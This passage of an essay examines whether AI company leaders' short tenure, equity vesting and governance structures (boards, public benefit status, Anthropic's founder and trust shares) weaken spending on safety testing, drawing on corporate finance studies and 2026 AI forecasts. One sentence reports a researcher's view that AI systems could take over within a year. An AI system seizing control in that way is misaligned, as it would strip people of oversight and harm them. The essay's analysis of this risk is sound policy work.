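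Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, forecasts "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In September 2026 Legg gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Legg also called it premature to say AGI had already been achieved. Full AGI, which could also produce exceptional work such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years after minimal AGI, Legg said in an interview covered by The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

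Outside the companies, forecasts differ widely. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that unless developers deliberately slow down, they will build an AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. By contrast, the median expert on a panel described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* expected AGI by 2050. That panel answered in mid-2026, before the latest evidence, and used a strict definition of AGI. The system had to be on sale, outperform a top-10% professional at almost all non-physical work, and cost no more than five times as much as that person.

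The AI Futures Project changed its forecast mainly because of a report from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, to AI and saw no clear obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

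These estimates are very uncertain. The tasks were easy to check, so the index behind the estimates may overstate progress on messier work, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that readers also have to trust METR's judgment, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than popular forecasts imply, and that the gap is growing.

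A lasting doubling in the speed of AI progress would change the decision rule considerably. A dangerous capability that was ten years away at the old pace would arrive in five. If it did harm as soon as it arrived, a chief executive with a 15% chance of leaving each year would have a 44% chance of still being in the job at that point, up from 20%. The appointee's chance would rise from 0.6% to about 8%.

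### Forecasts of harm

Serious harm from AI could come years after AGI arrives, or before it. If a capability arrives in two years but does serious damage only eight years later, the chief executive has a 72% chance of still being in post when it arrives and a 20% chance when the damage occurs. Free Press Journal reports that Hassabis warned of a serious AI security incident within about two years unless companies and governments raise their safety standards, which could be before he expects AGI.

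METR treated research speed and danger as separate questions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gives one of the few near dates for the harm itself. He thinks AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If a takeover came that soon, almost every current leader would still be in office.

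Leaders can leave before the date arrives, even when it is near. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and handed over its daily operations in August 2026, saying that AGI felt close. He stayed on as DeepMind's chair and became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026). He still has much influence and reputation at stake, so his r is probably well above zero.

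### Leaders who doubt the danger

Some leaders may refuse to pay for safety because they don't believe in the risk. If they think a model is almost harmless, they must also think that testing it would prevent almost no harm, so A is close to zero and no term of office is long enough to make the tests worthwhile. Some people with no product to sell have similar doubts. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, that he saw little cause for concern in Anthropic's evidence that AI was speeding up the company's work.

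Other leaders may accept that AI is dangerous but expect to control it. Jones told Gilson that a laboratory may keep racing because it thinks it is safer than its rivals. Such a leader might believe that a delay would increase the danger by letting a careless company win.

Public positions on slowing down don't show which explanation is right. Jensen Huang, who has run Nvidia since 1993, opposed Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown, so short tenure can't be his reason. But Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers use, so a slowdown could reduce its sales whatever Huang believes about the danger. Leaders who believe in the danger don't necessarily slow down. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Amodei made his call in September, while METR was still measuring how much faster Anthropic had become. But much of that speed-up came before the call,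 and the company later postponed a training run.

A survey could better show whether doubt about the danger or short tenure is the obstacle. Researchers would ask leaders how likely they think serious harm is and how long they expect to stay in post. They would then ask them all to assume a 1% danger, vary its date at random, and ask how long a delay they would accept. If doubt was the obstacle, leaders who had dismissed the danger should now accept a delay, whether or not they expect to leave soon. If tenure was the obstacle, those about to leave should still accept a shorter delay than those who will stay. That gap should disappear if the imagined catastrophe would kill the leaders too. Impatience, by contrast, would shorten the delay they accept whether or not the catastrophe would kill them.

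*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared the forecasts of five groups, including AI company employees and policy researchers, so measuring beliefs is feasible. None of the groups consisted of directors or legislators, and the questions were about the economy, not safety costs.

Leaders give up nothing by answering a survey, so their actions after new evidence would be a stronger test. Some forecasts moved earlier within days of METR's report, while nobody's term of office changed. But an earlier date also makes every leader more likely to be in office when the harm comes, so both explanations predict more willingness to pay for safety. Founders with secure control are a better comparison because they already expected to be in charge at that point. If they became more willing to accept delays, a change in belief would be the more likely cause.

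A leader's job may shape what they believe, or at least what they say. Hassabis's forecast moved from around 2030 in May 2026 to 2028 or 2029 in October, and he gave up running DeepMind between the two forecasts. New evidence also arrived in those months, so the change of job may not have affected his forecast. Tom's Guide reports that he acknowledged using some urgent language to make governments and the public take AI more seriously, so his public forecasts are an imperfect guide to his private ones.

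## What company studies show about tenure, pay and spending on the future

Economists have tested whether tenure and pay affect long-term spending at thousands of companies. They usually measure spending on research, buildings and equipment, because companies rarely publish what they spend on safety. Safety testing resembles research in that the company pays now and benefits later, if at all. But much of the benefit of safety goes to people outside the company, so an executive who funds research generously may still neglect safety.

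### What finance executives said they would do

For *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal surveyed 401 financial executives and interviewed 20 more. If their company was about to miss an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and about 55% said they would delay a new project even if that slightly reduced the company's value. Separately, 78% said they would give up some value to make earnings smoother, though 52% would accept only a small loss and 2% a large one.

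Maintenance is the item on that list closest to safety, and outsiders can't easily see when it is cut. But the survey didn't measure how much the executives cut. Only about a tenth of those contacted replied, and they may not be typical. The survey also had no question about how long respondents expected to stay in their jobs, so the answers show pressure from earnings targets rather than an effect of short tenure.

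### The last years in office

In *Executive Incentives and the Horizon Problem*, Dechow and Sloan (1991) compared chief executives' final years with their earlier ones at companies in industries that do a lot of research. Research spending grew more slowly in the final years, but the slowdown was smaller for chief executives who owned more of the company's shares.

They found no similar fall in spending on assets such as machinery. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over several years but charge most research against profit at once, so cutting research raises this year's earnings more than an equal cut to machinery. If departing chief executives had simply lost interest in the future, both kinds of spending should have fallen. Spending on safety testing goes mostly to salaries and computing time, which, like research, usually reduce profit straight away.

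However, a company in trouble may both cut research and replace its chief executive. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993), in *Financial Performance Surrounding CEO Turnover*, examined research, advertising and capital spending around chief executives' departures. They concluded that if chief executives were manipulating this spending at all, they did so mainly at companies that were already performing badly. The evidence that chief executives' last years in office affect this spending is therefore weaker than Dechow and Sloan's result suggests.

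### When shares vest

Stein's model predicts that chief executives who are about to sell shares will cut more long-term spending. But comparing those who sell with those who don't is misleading, because a chief executive who privately expects bad news may both sell shares and cut investment. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) avoids this problem by looking at when shares and options vest. Boards usually set vesting dates several years ahead, and chief executives tend to sell when their equity vests.

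The study covers US companies from 2006 to 2010, with 26,724 quarters of data. No equity vested in 62% of the quarters, and the average amount vesting was $785,000 per quarter. The study compares each company with itself over time, so permanent differences between cautious and ambitious companies don't affect the result. When vesting rose by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), growth in research and capital spending fell by 0.2% of the company's assets over a year. That equals 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million at the median company.

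Chief executives also seem to have promoted the higher earnings to investors. In quarters when more shares vested, companies were more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance, and analysts raised their forecasts. The chief executives tended to sell shares just after the guidance came out.

To time vesting for quarters with few good projects, boards would have had to predict those quarters years ahead, and the result held when Edmans and colleagues counted only awards at least two years old. Other costs didn't fall, as they probably would have if chief executives had been cutting waste. The study still can't prove that the lost projects were worth funding, because it measures how much companies invested and not how well.

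*The long term consequences of short term incentives* (Edmans, 2019) addresses that gap by examining share buybacks and takeovers, whose later results are easier to follow. Both became more common when more of a chief executive's equity vested, and the companies' shares did worse over the following years. This makes it harder to argue that the chief executives were acting efficiently.

Neither tenure, age nor being new to the job had a statistically significant effect on investment in the vesting study. The study measured tenure as years already served, which is a poor predictor of whether someone is about to leave. The result is evidence against the idea that long-serving chief executives are generally more patient, but it provides little evidence about those in their final year.

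### A rule that removed vesting periods

A second test uses a 2005 accounting change that required US companies to charge the cost of unvested options against their profits. Ladika and Sautner, in *Managerial Short-Termism and Investment*, studied 723 companies that avoided the charge by letting their chief executives' options vest early. Early vesting cut their incentives from unvested equity by 78%.

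The rule applied from each company's first financial year starting after 15 June 2005. Companies whose financial year ended between June and December therefore had to comply before those whose year ended between January and May. Most had chosen their year-end long before, so the compliance date was close to random. The first group was more likely to speed up vesting in 2005, and the second in 2006. Each group also tended to cut investment in the year when it was more likely to speed up vesting, which makes a general economic change an unlikely cause.

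The median company cut investment by $14 million. The companies then reported higher earnings and beat analysts' forecasts more often. Over the next year, their chief executives exercised 65% more options and sold most of the resulting shares. According to a Frankfurt School summary, a one-standard-deviation increase in the share of options vesting early cut investment by 41% of its previous average. That cut is much larger than the 11% in the vesting-date study, perhaps because the rule removed years of waiting at once. But companies chose whether to speed up vesting, and those that did may have been unusually worried about short-term earnings.

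Early vesting also made chief executives more likely to leave. *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity* (Jochem, Ladika and Sautner, 2015) found that it let them keep an extra $1.5 million when they left, and that their rate of voluntary departure rose from 6% to 19%. Some of those who cut investment may therefore have been preparing to leave. Unvested shares raise p in the earlier decision rule, because executives stay to collect them. Studies that treat tenure and pay as separate influences can miss this effect of pay on tenure.

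### Close votes on long-term pay

*Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017) comes close to an experiment on whether lengthening executives' incentives makes them invest more. It uses 808 proposals for more long-term executive pay that shareholders voted on between 1997 and 2012. A company where 50.1% of votes favor such a proposal is probably much like one where 49.9% do, so comparing narrow wins with narrow defeats resembles assigning long-term pay at random.

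On the day of the vote, shares in companies that narrowly passed a proposal did 1.14% better than shares in companies that narrowly rejected one. That is about $160 million at the median company in the sample, which was worth $14.2 billion. Profits at the companies that passed a proposal fell slightly the next year and then rose. These companies also spent more on research and produced more patents, including more that became either great successes or failures.

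Only 65 of the votes were within five percentage points of the threshold, so the result depends heavily on a small group. Flammer and Bansal fit a curve on each side of the threshold, using the other votes to estimate what should happen near it. Gelman and Imbens (2019) warn in *Why High-Order Polynomials Should Not Be Used in Regression Discontinuity Designs* that curves this flexible can give unreliable estimates, though a simpler curve produced similar results here. Long-term pay rose after proposals passed, even though the votes weren't binding. The companies resembled others with activist shareholders, so the findings may not apply to founder-controlled companies.

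Companies also earned better ratings for their treatment of employees and the environment after the proposals passed. Of all the results from these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that long-term pay helps people other than shareholders. But the ratings counted good practices without subtracting bad ones, so a company could score well for its recycling program even if it polluted a river.

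*The Vote Is Cast*, another study of close votes, suggests that not every investment cut is short-sighted. Cuñat, Gine and Guadalupe examined proposals to strengthen shareholders' control over companies. Adopting one raised a company's value by 2.8%. Capital spending and takeovers fell, yet long-term performance improved, so at least some of the abandoned spending was probably wasteful.

### Evidence against widespread short-termism

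Steven Kaplan of the University of Chicago doubts that short-termism does much damage to American companies as a whole. In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), he notes that critics have made this complaint since around 1980. If they were right, companies should have run short of profitable products by then, but profits were historically high as a share of the economy. Private investors should also have earned unusually high returns by funding the long-term projects that listed companies neglected, and Kaplan found little sign that they had.

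Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, adds in *Missing the Target* (2022) that American research spending has grown, and that investors have placed very high values on technology companies whose profits were far in the future. Capital spending has weakened, but it has also weakened in countries where the stock market matters less.

A cut of 0.2% of assets in certain quarters would hardly affect these national figures, so they don't contradict the company studies. But they make it unlikely that short-term pay has severely damaged research in general. They are weaker evidence about safety, because a company can increase its research budget while spending a smaller share of it on testing, and a company that leaves others to pay for its accidents may report higher profits for decades. Roe argues that such harm to outsiders is a separate problem from short-termism, since a company that plans very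 far ahead could cause it too.

### DuPont's decision in 1984

*Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) describes a case that supports Roe's distinction. The American chemical company DuPont used a toxic substance called PFOA to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. PFOA doesn't break down in the environment, and it builds up in human blood. In 1984, DuPont found it in local drinking water. The heads of nine business units met scientific and legal staff that May to decide whether to stop using PFOA, incinerate the waste, or carry on as before. DuPont carried on and more than doubled production.

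Internal documents that came out during later lawsuits show that the incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. Over time, these costs were worth about $19 million in 1984 dollars. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the pollution did at least $369 million of damage to the health of the 70,000 people living nearby, so the incinerator was clearly worth buying for society.

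For shareholders it was less clear. DuPont eventually paid about $1.1 billion in settlements and fines, but most of it came between 21 and 33 years later. At the 1984 interest rate of 9.8%, the payments were worth only about $100 million when the executives met. A company that cares only about its own money will buy the incinerator if

**q × $100 million > $19 million**

where q is the chance that someone will discover the pollution and make the company pay. The chance therefore had to exceed 19%, and Shapira and Zingales think the executives would have put it lower. The outside world learned of the pollution only after a farming family's cattle died, and a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies took their case. High interest rates also mattered. At 5%, the same payments would have been worth about $300 million in 1984, although the incinerator's future running costs would have weighed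 more heavily too.

By the time the news came out, the managers from the 1980s had died, retired or escaped mention in the press, so the r in the decision rule was close to zero for them. But longer tenure might not have changed the decision, because a patient shareholder could have made the same choice. Shares that executives had to hold for thirty years would have exposed them to the $100 million of discounted penalties, but not to the $369 million cost of the illness.

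One famous disaster can't show how often companies make such choices, and the calculation assumes that the executives could foresee the eventual penalties. They may also have believed the danger was small. A memo on the meeting recorded a consensus that long-term exposure to low levels of PFOA was not a health hazard. But DuPont had already moved women out of the unit that handled PFOA after finding birth defects in two of seven babies it monitored. It then chose not to investigate the wider danger, and managers whose bonuses depend on profit have a reason to avoid such investigations.

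### Bank executives before 2008

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) compared large US banks' performance during the 2008 financial crisis with how each had paid its chief executive beforehand. Banks whose chief executives stood to gain or lose more alongside shareholders did no better than others, and by some measures they did worse. Banks that relied more on options or cash bonuses did no worse than others. These findings are evidence against the common view that badly designed pay caused the crisis by letting bankers collect bonuses for risky loans and leave before the losses arrived.

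The chief executives had not sold their shares ahead of the crisis either. In 2006 the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times a year's pay, so the collapse cost them a great deal. Fahlenbrach and Stulz concluded that the chief executives probably hadn't foreseen the crisis.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) reached a different view in *The Wages of Failure* after adding up what the top five executives at each of two failed banks had received since 2000. The Bear Stearns executives received about $1.4 billion from cash bonuses and share sales, and the Lehman Brothers executives about $1 billion. These sums were much larger than the value of the shares they had held in 2000, so they were far richer than in 2000 even after losing almost all the value of their remaining shares in 2008.

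Both findings can be true, because the executives lost heavily in the crash but had already gained more during the boom. An executive who chose a risky strategy in 2003 could expect years of bonuses before any loss, and could then lose only the stock they still held. Still, the totals don't prove that anyone took risks to earn that money. Most of the executives did not sell everything in 2006, though they would have been richer if they had.

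The results for chief executives with large shareholdings are more relevant to AI. A bank's shareholders keep the profit when a risk succeeds, while its lenders and the government bear much of the loss when it fails. Giving a chief executive more shares can therefore encourage risks that are bad for everyone else. An AI developer's shareholders are in a similar position if an accident could do more damage than the company can pay for.

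### Paying for what is easy to measure

A board could try to correct this by adding safety to the bonus formula. *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains why that can fail. If someone has two tasks and only one is measurable, rewarding that one draws effort away from the other.

Suppose an executive at an AI developer divides their time between preparing launches, which the board can measure, and improving safety tests, which it can't. The executive would do some of both for a fixed salary, out of professional pride. The best launch bonus for the company is then

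**a = (L − d × T) / (1 + R)**

where

- a is the bonus for each extra month of launch work;
- L is what that month is worth to the company;
- d is how many months of testing the executive gives up for it;
- T is what a month of testing is worth to the company;
- R is higher when results depend more on luck or the executive dislikes risk more.

Suppose a month of launch work is worth $1 million and displaces half a month of testing, and luck plays no part, so R is zero. If a month of testing is also worth $1 million, the best bonus is $500,000. If it is worth $2 million, the best bonus is zero, and the company should pay a flat salary. But if the board counts only the benefit to shareholders, and just $500,000 of that $2 million reaches them, it will set the bonus at $750,000, and the executive will do less testing than the public needs.

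Holmström and Milgrom also suggest giving the two tasks to different people. A launch manager could then earn a bonus while the head of testing receives a salary that doesn't depend on launches.

The drilling company Transocean shows what can happen when a safety bonus relies on the wrong measure. Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 people. A quarter of its executives' annual bonus formula depended on safety, which the company measured by how often workers were injured and how serious its incidents could have been. Transocean told shareholders that 2010 was its best year ever for safety by those statistics. Its executives received about two-thirds of the target safety bonus, which they gave to a fund for the victims' families after a public outcry.

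In an invented example, a company has 18,000 workers and 130 are injured in a year, a rate of 0.72 per hundred. Eleven more casualties from an explosion would raise the rate to only 0.78. If the company had cut ordinary injuries by a third since the previous year, it would still report a large improvement. Most of those injuries are falls and cuts, which are a poor guide to the chance of an explosion. An AI developer that paid executives for keeping down reported misuse incidents could make the same mistake, and would give staff a reason to report fewer incidents.

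Microsoft relies more on judgment. In 2024, a US government review board blamed avoidable errors at Microsoft for a breach of officials' email accounts. The company then tied a third of the individual-performance part of senior executives' bonuses to a board committee's assessment of their cybersecurity work. A committee whose members understand the subject can consider dangers that statistics don't measure.

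However, the amounts were small compared with Microsoft's stock awards. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked for a smaller cash bonus for the 2024 financial year and received $5.2 million instead of about $10.7 million. He still received $79.1 million in total, including roughly $71 million in stock awards, so the smaller bonus reduced his total pay by about 6%. No published study appears to show whether the new bonus rule has made Microsoft's products more secure.

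### Holding pay back and taking it back

Regulators responded to the bank failures by making bankers wait for part of their pay and return some of it if harm came to light. Since 2015, British rules have required large banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years after the award, and the period can extend to ten years for senior managers under investigation. Britain also made the most senior bankers wait up to seven years for their full bonus, but shortened the wait to four years in 2025.

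Powers to cancel or take back pay can cost an executive a lot when harm emerges quickly. After staff at the US bank Wells Fargo opened accounts that customers had not asked for, the board cancelled or took back about $69 million from its former chief executive, John Stumpf. These powers would not cover a slower disaster. A seven-year clawback on DuPont executives' 1984 bonuses would have expired in 1991, six years before the company's first fine over PFOA.

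The main American rule is much narrower. In 2022, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) told stock exchanges to make listed companies recover executives' bonuses when the companies have to correct their accounts. The rule covers bonuses from the three years before the correction and applies even to executives who did nothing wrong. But if a company's accounts were accurate, the rule doesn't require it to recover bonuses, even if its product causes a catastrophe.

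Clawbacks can also lead executives to manipulate profits in other ways, as Holmström and Milgrom's model would predict. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management after Voluntary Adoption of Compensation Clawback Provisions* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015) examines US companies that adopted clawbacks for misstated accounts before they had to. These companies used fewer accounting tricks to raise reported profits, but they made more cuts to spending such as research, and the total amount of manipulation stayed about the same. If executives fear losing pay over misstated accounts but not over weak safety tests, cutting the tests becomes a less risky way for them to reach a profit target.

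### Pay at AI developers

SpaceX, which had merged with the AI developer xAI, filed the prospectus for its stock market listing in May 2026, and Anthropic filed its own in October. The prospectuses show what these two frontier developers reward their leaders for. The table combines details from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* and Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX to Reward Musk for Mars Colony With 1 Million People* (2026).

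| Award | When it vests | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive: 1.7 million stock units, 2025 | One-twelfth in February 2026, then quarterly | Continued service; Anthropic's listing documents take effect |
| Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief: 14 million options, 2024 | A quarter after one year, then monthly for three years | Continued service |
| Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive: 1 billion shares, 2026 | In 15 equal parts | Market value of up to $7.5 trillion; one million people living on Mars; continued employment |

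None of the vesting conditions reported from either prospectus concerns AI safety. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic CEO's $18 Million Pay Was Mostly Stock And Options* reports that Anthropic's 2026 executive awards had a "performance" condition, but this too refers to the listing. Private companies often include such a condition so that staff don't owe tax on shares they can't yet sell. It still gives executives a personal reason to avoid anything that might delay the listing, such as a long pause for safety. Even so, Amodei announced a delay to the next model's training about five weeks after the company filed the prospectus.

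Amodei's stock units from 2025 were worth about $30.3 million at the end of that year. If they vest in twelve equal parts, the last will vest in late 2028. Each part would be worth about $2.5 million at the end-2025 price, around three times the quarterly average in the vesting-date study. That study is a reason to check whether spending on tests dips in the quarters when large awards vest, but a steady schedule like this one would make any dip hard to detect.

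These awards are small compared with what the founders already own. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei made US$18 million in 2025*, Amodei and the other founders have said they will give 80% of their Anthropic shares to charity. The pledge reduces how much they would personally gain from a higher share price, but they may want one just as much, since it would also give their charities more to spend.

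In October 2026, Anthropic agreed that if it dismisses Amodei in certain circumstances, he will receive up to two years' salary and some of his awards will vest early. This could make it easier for him to defend an unpopular delay, by reducing the fear of losing options that Laux links to short-termism. But it would also protect him if the board dismissed him for neglecting safety, unless the agreement excludes such cases.

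Anthropic's outside directors will get $100,000 a year in cash and, from 2027, $325,000 in shares, so about three-quarters of their basic pay will depend on the share price. According to Financial Express, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who chairs the trust that can elect most of the board, receives a fixed fee instead. This is consistent with the multitask model, because outsiders can hardly measure how well a trustee protects the public.

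Musk's award has by far the longest horizon. Fortune (2026) reports that each part requires both a target market value and the Mars settlement, and that Musk must still be working for SpaceX when the board certifies the result. An AI catastrophe that destroyed the company or killed Musk would end any chance of collecting, so the award gives him a reason to care about disasters decades away.

But it pays nothing for avoiding smaller disasters, and speed may help reach both targets. Suppose a cautious strategy gives a 10% chance of meeting them, while a reckless one gives a 15% chance, along with a 5% chance of an accident that kills many people but leaves SpaceX intact. The reckless strategy would raise Musk's expected payout from the award by half. The accident could still cost him money by reducing the value of the shares he already owns, which Fortune (2026) put at about $700 billion before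 the listing. Another part of his pay depends on building data centers in space, which rewards him for expanding the computing power available for AI.

Annual pay figures at Alphabet, Google's parent company, understate how much executive pay depends on the share price. The Straits Times reports that Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, officially received $10.9 million in 2025, most of it for personal security. A broader measure, which includes changes in the value of his unvested shares, gives $213.9 million. A safety bonus the size of Nadella's $5.5 million reduction would be only about 3% of that. If a three-month delay lowered the share price by even a few percent, Pichai could lose more on his shares than the bonus would pay him.

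## Whether boards, trusts and founder control protect safety spending

Executives with large shareholdings still answer to a board, which sets their pay, approves the budget and can replace a chief executive who neglects safety. Some AI developers have also given founders, a trust or a charity enough power to override ordinary investors. This can give decision-makers a longer time horizon or change the goal they have to pursue. It can also just move power from one group to another, in which case safety depends on what the new group wants.

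### What directors can do, and for whom

Directors who doubt a model's safety can order more tests, pay for an outside assessment or refuse to approve the launch. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee for such questions. Its members are Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL.

Many boards review AI only a few times a year. In Corporate Board Member's April 2026 survey of 109 chief executives and directors of US companies, *CEO-Board Survey Finds Big Workforce Changes Ahead Due To AI*, about half said their boards reviewed AI strategy and risk quarterly, 17% said continuously, and 13% reported no formal review. In another of its surveys, *Shareholder Pressure, AI And Economic Volatility Erode Long-Term Planning, Survey Finds*, only 19% of public-company directors said their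 boards planned for scenarios based on five-year assumptions. Few respondents to either survey are likely to work for a frontier developer.

The law also limits how much directors can spend on other people's safety, because directors of an ordinary Delaware corporation must put shareholders first. Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, note that directors can usually get away with giving up profit for the public if the sacrifice is modest or occasional. A large sacrifice is harder to defend. The tests in the earlier example cost $100 million but were worth only $20 million to shareholders, so an ordinary board had a good legal reason to refuse them, even though they were worth $500 million to everyone together.

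Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of other people the company affects, and a public benefit named in its charter. Neither the statute nor any court ruling specifies how much weight each should get. In the example, shareholders would lose $80 million overall and everyone else would gain $480 million. A board could therefore approve the tests even if it gave a shareholder's dollar almost six times the weight of anyone else's.

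In La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter to show how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary company. Twitter's directors had a duty to accept Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong owner, because it was far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the other consequences of selling.

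But a board that refuses the tests has almost as much legal protection as one that approves them. According to Fried and Reiter, a balancing decision stands if the directors were informed, had no personal stake in it, and made a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. People outside the company cannot sue to enforce the public benefit. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, told TIME in 2024 that this legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate." The form lowers k in the decision rule, because directors who pay for safety have less reason to fear a lawsuit. It does not lengthen their horizon, and they can still lose their seats if the people who elected them object.

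### How protected managers behave elsewhere

Companies can protect directors from shareholders by staggering their elections. Typically, the board splits into three groups that serve three-year terms, and one group faces election each year. An investor who wants to replace a majority then has to win two annual elections instead of one. Founders can also protect themselves with supervoting shares, which carry extra votes and let them keep control after selling most of the company. Both arrangements raise p and make decision-makers less likely to lose their jobs over a delay for safety.

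Managers do not necessarily use protection from takeovers to invest in the future. In 2003, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan compared American companies before and after state laws made hostile takeovers harder. Protected companies paid higher wages and closed fewer old plants, but they also opened fewer new ones, and their productivity fell. Managers seem to have used this protection mainly to avoid difficult decisions.

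In 2009, Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie published a study of companies with supervoting shares, which can give insiders a larger share of the votes than of the ownership. Where that gap was wider, chief executives earned more and the companies more often made takeovers that hurt shareholders.

The evidence on staggered boards is more mixed. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in 2005 that companies with staggered boards were worth less than others, although this may be partly because weak companies are keener to protect their directors. Martijn Cremers, Lubomir Litov and Simone Sepe followed companies over time and reported in 2017 that changing to a staggered board did not appear to lower their value. The change was associated with higher value at companies engaged in innovation.

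AI developers resemble those innovative companies, so the last result is encouraging for long-term research. But these studies measured productivity and shareholder value, and a protected manager could do well on both while neglecting harm to outsiders. The results are a reason to find out what protected managers want before counting on them to pay for safety.

### Anthropic's founders and trust

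Anthropic will keep public investors from controlling the company after its stock market listing. Its seven founders will direct a single "Class F" share through Founder LLC, and the independent Long-Term Benefit Trust will hold a single "Class T" share. The table combines details from NDTV Profit, La Nación and The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*.

| Group | Power | Main limit |
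|---|---|---|
| Public investors (Class A) | One vote per share, but never more than 49.9% of votes on general matters | The founders can outvote them |
| The seven founders (Class F) | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of three of the seven directors | They cannot elect or remove the trust's directors |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust (Class T) | Elects and removes three directors and nominates a fourth | It needs a board committee's consent to the fourth, and cannot dismiss the chief executive |
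| Employees other than founders (Class E) | Votes on limited matters | No vote on most questions |
| Business partners such as Google and Amazon (Class N) | Almost no votes | The shares generally become Class A if sold to an unrelated buyer |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so four of them can decide, regardless of how much of the company they own. Dario Amodei owns about 2%, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*, and the other founders' holdings are nearly the same size. A safety delay that took $10 billion off the company's value would cost each founder about $200 million, or about $40 million excluding the 80% they have pledged to charity. Other shareholders would together lose about $8.6 billion. The founders can afford a delay that other shareholders would reject, but they could also make a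 reckless decision and leave other shareholders with most of the losses.

A founder loses the vote after leaving the company or selling too many shares. Like unvested stock, this gives founders a reason to stay. They could keep control for decades as long as at least three of them remain. If fewer than three remain, their control will end after about three more years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

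The trust's power depends heavily on the seventh director. The trust nominates this director, but cannot appoint or remove them without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which Anthropic expects the founders to control. If the trust wants to delay a model and the three directors elected by the founders and other shareholders oppose it, the delay needs all four remaining votes. If each of the trust's own three directors has an 80% chance of supporting the delay, and the seventh has a 50% chance, it passes about 26% of the time. If the trust could freely choose a seventh director who was also 80% likely to agree, the chance would be 41%.

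The trust's formal power to elect most of the board even helps the founders. Because of it, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from having an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that can block the trust's choice.

Gadinis points out that the trust cannot make everyday decisions for directors or managers. Trustees who disagree with those decisions have to go to the effort of removing directors, and may be unable to remove a majority. Gadinis thinks public scrutiny may prove as powerful as these rules, since a listed company has to answer many more questions.

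Zvi Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. Fried and Reiter describe a similar power that an older version of the rules gave to investors, a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. Anthropic never said how large the majority had to be. Fried and Reiter think the kill switch discouraged trustees from provoking investors, and in Gioino (2026), *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, Fried calls it the feature that made the arrangement workable. But a trustee who expects the owners to retaliate may also give in when a delay is justified.

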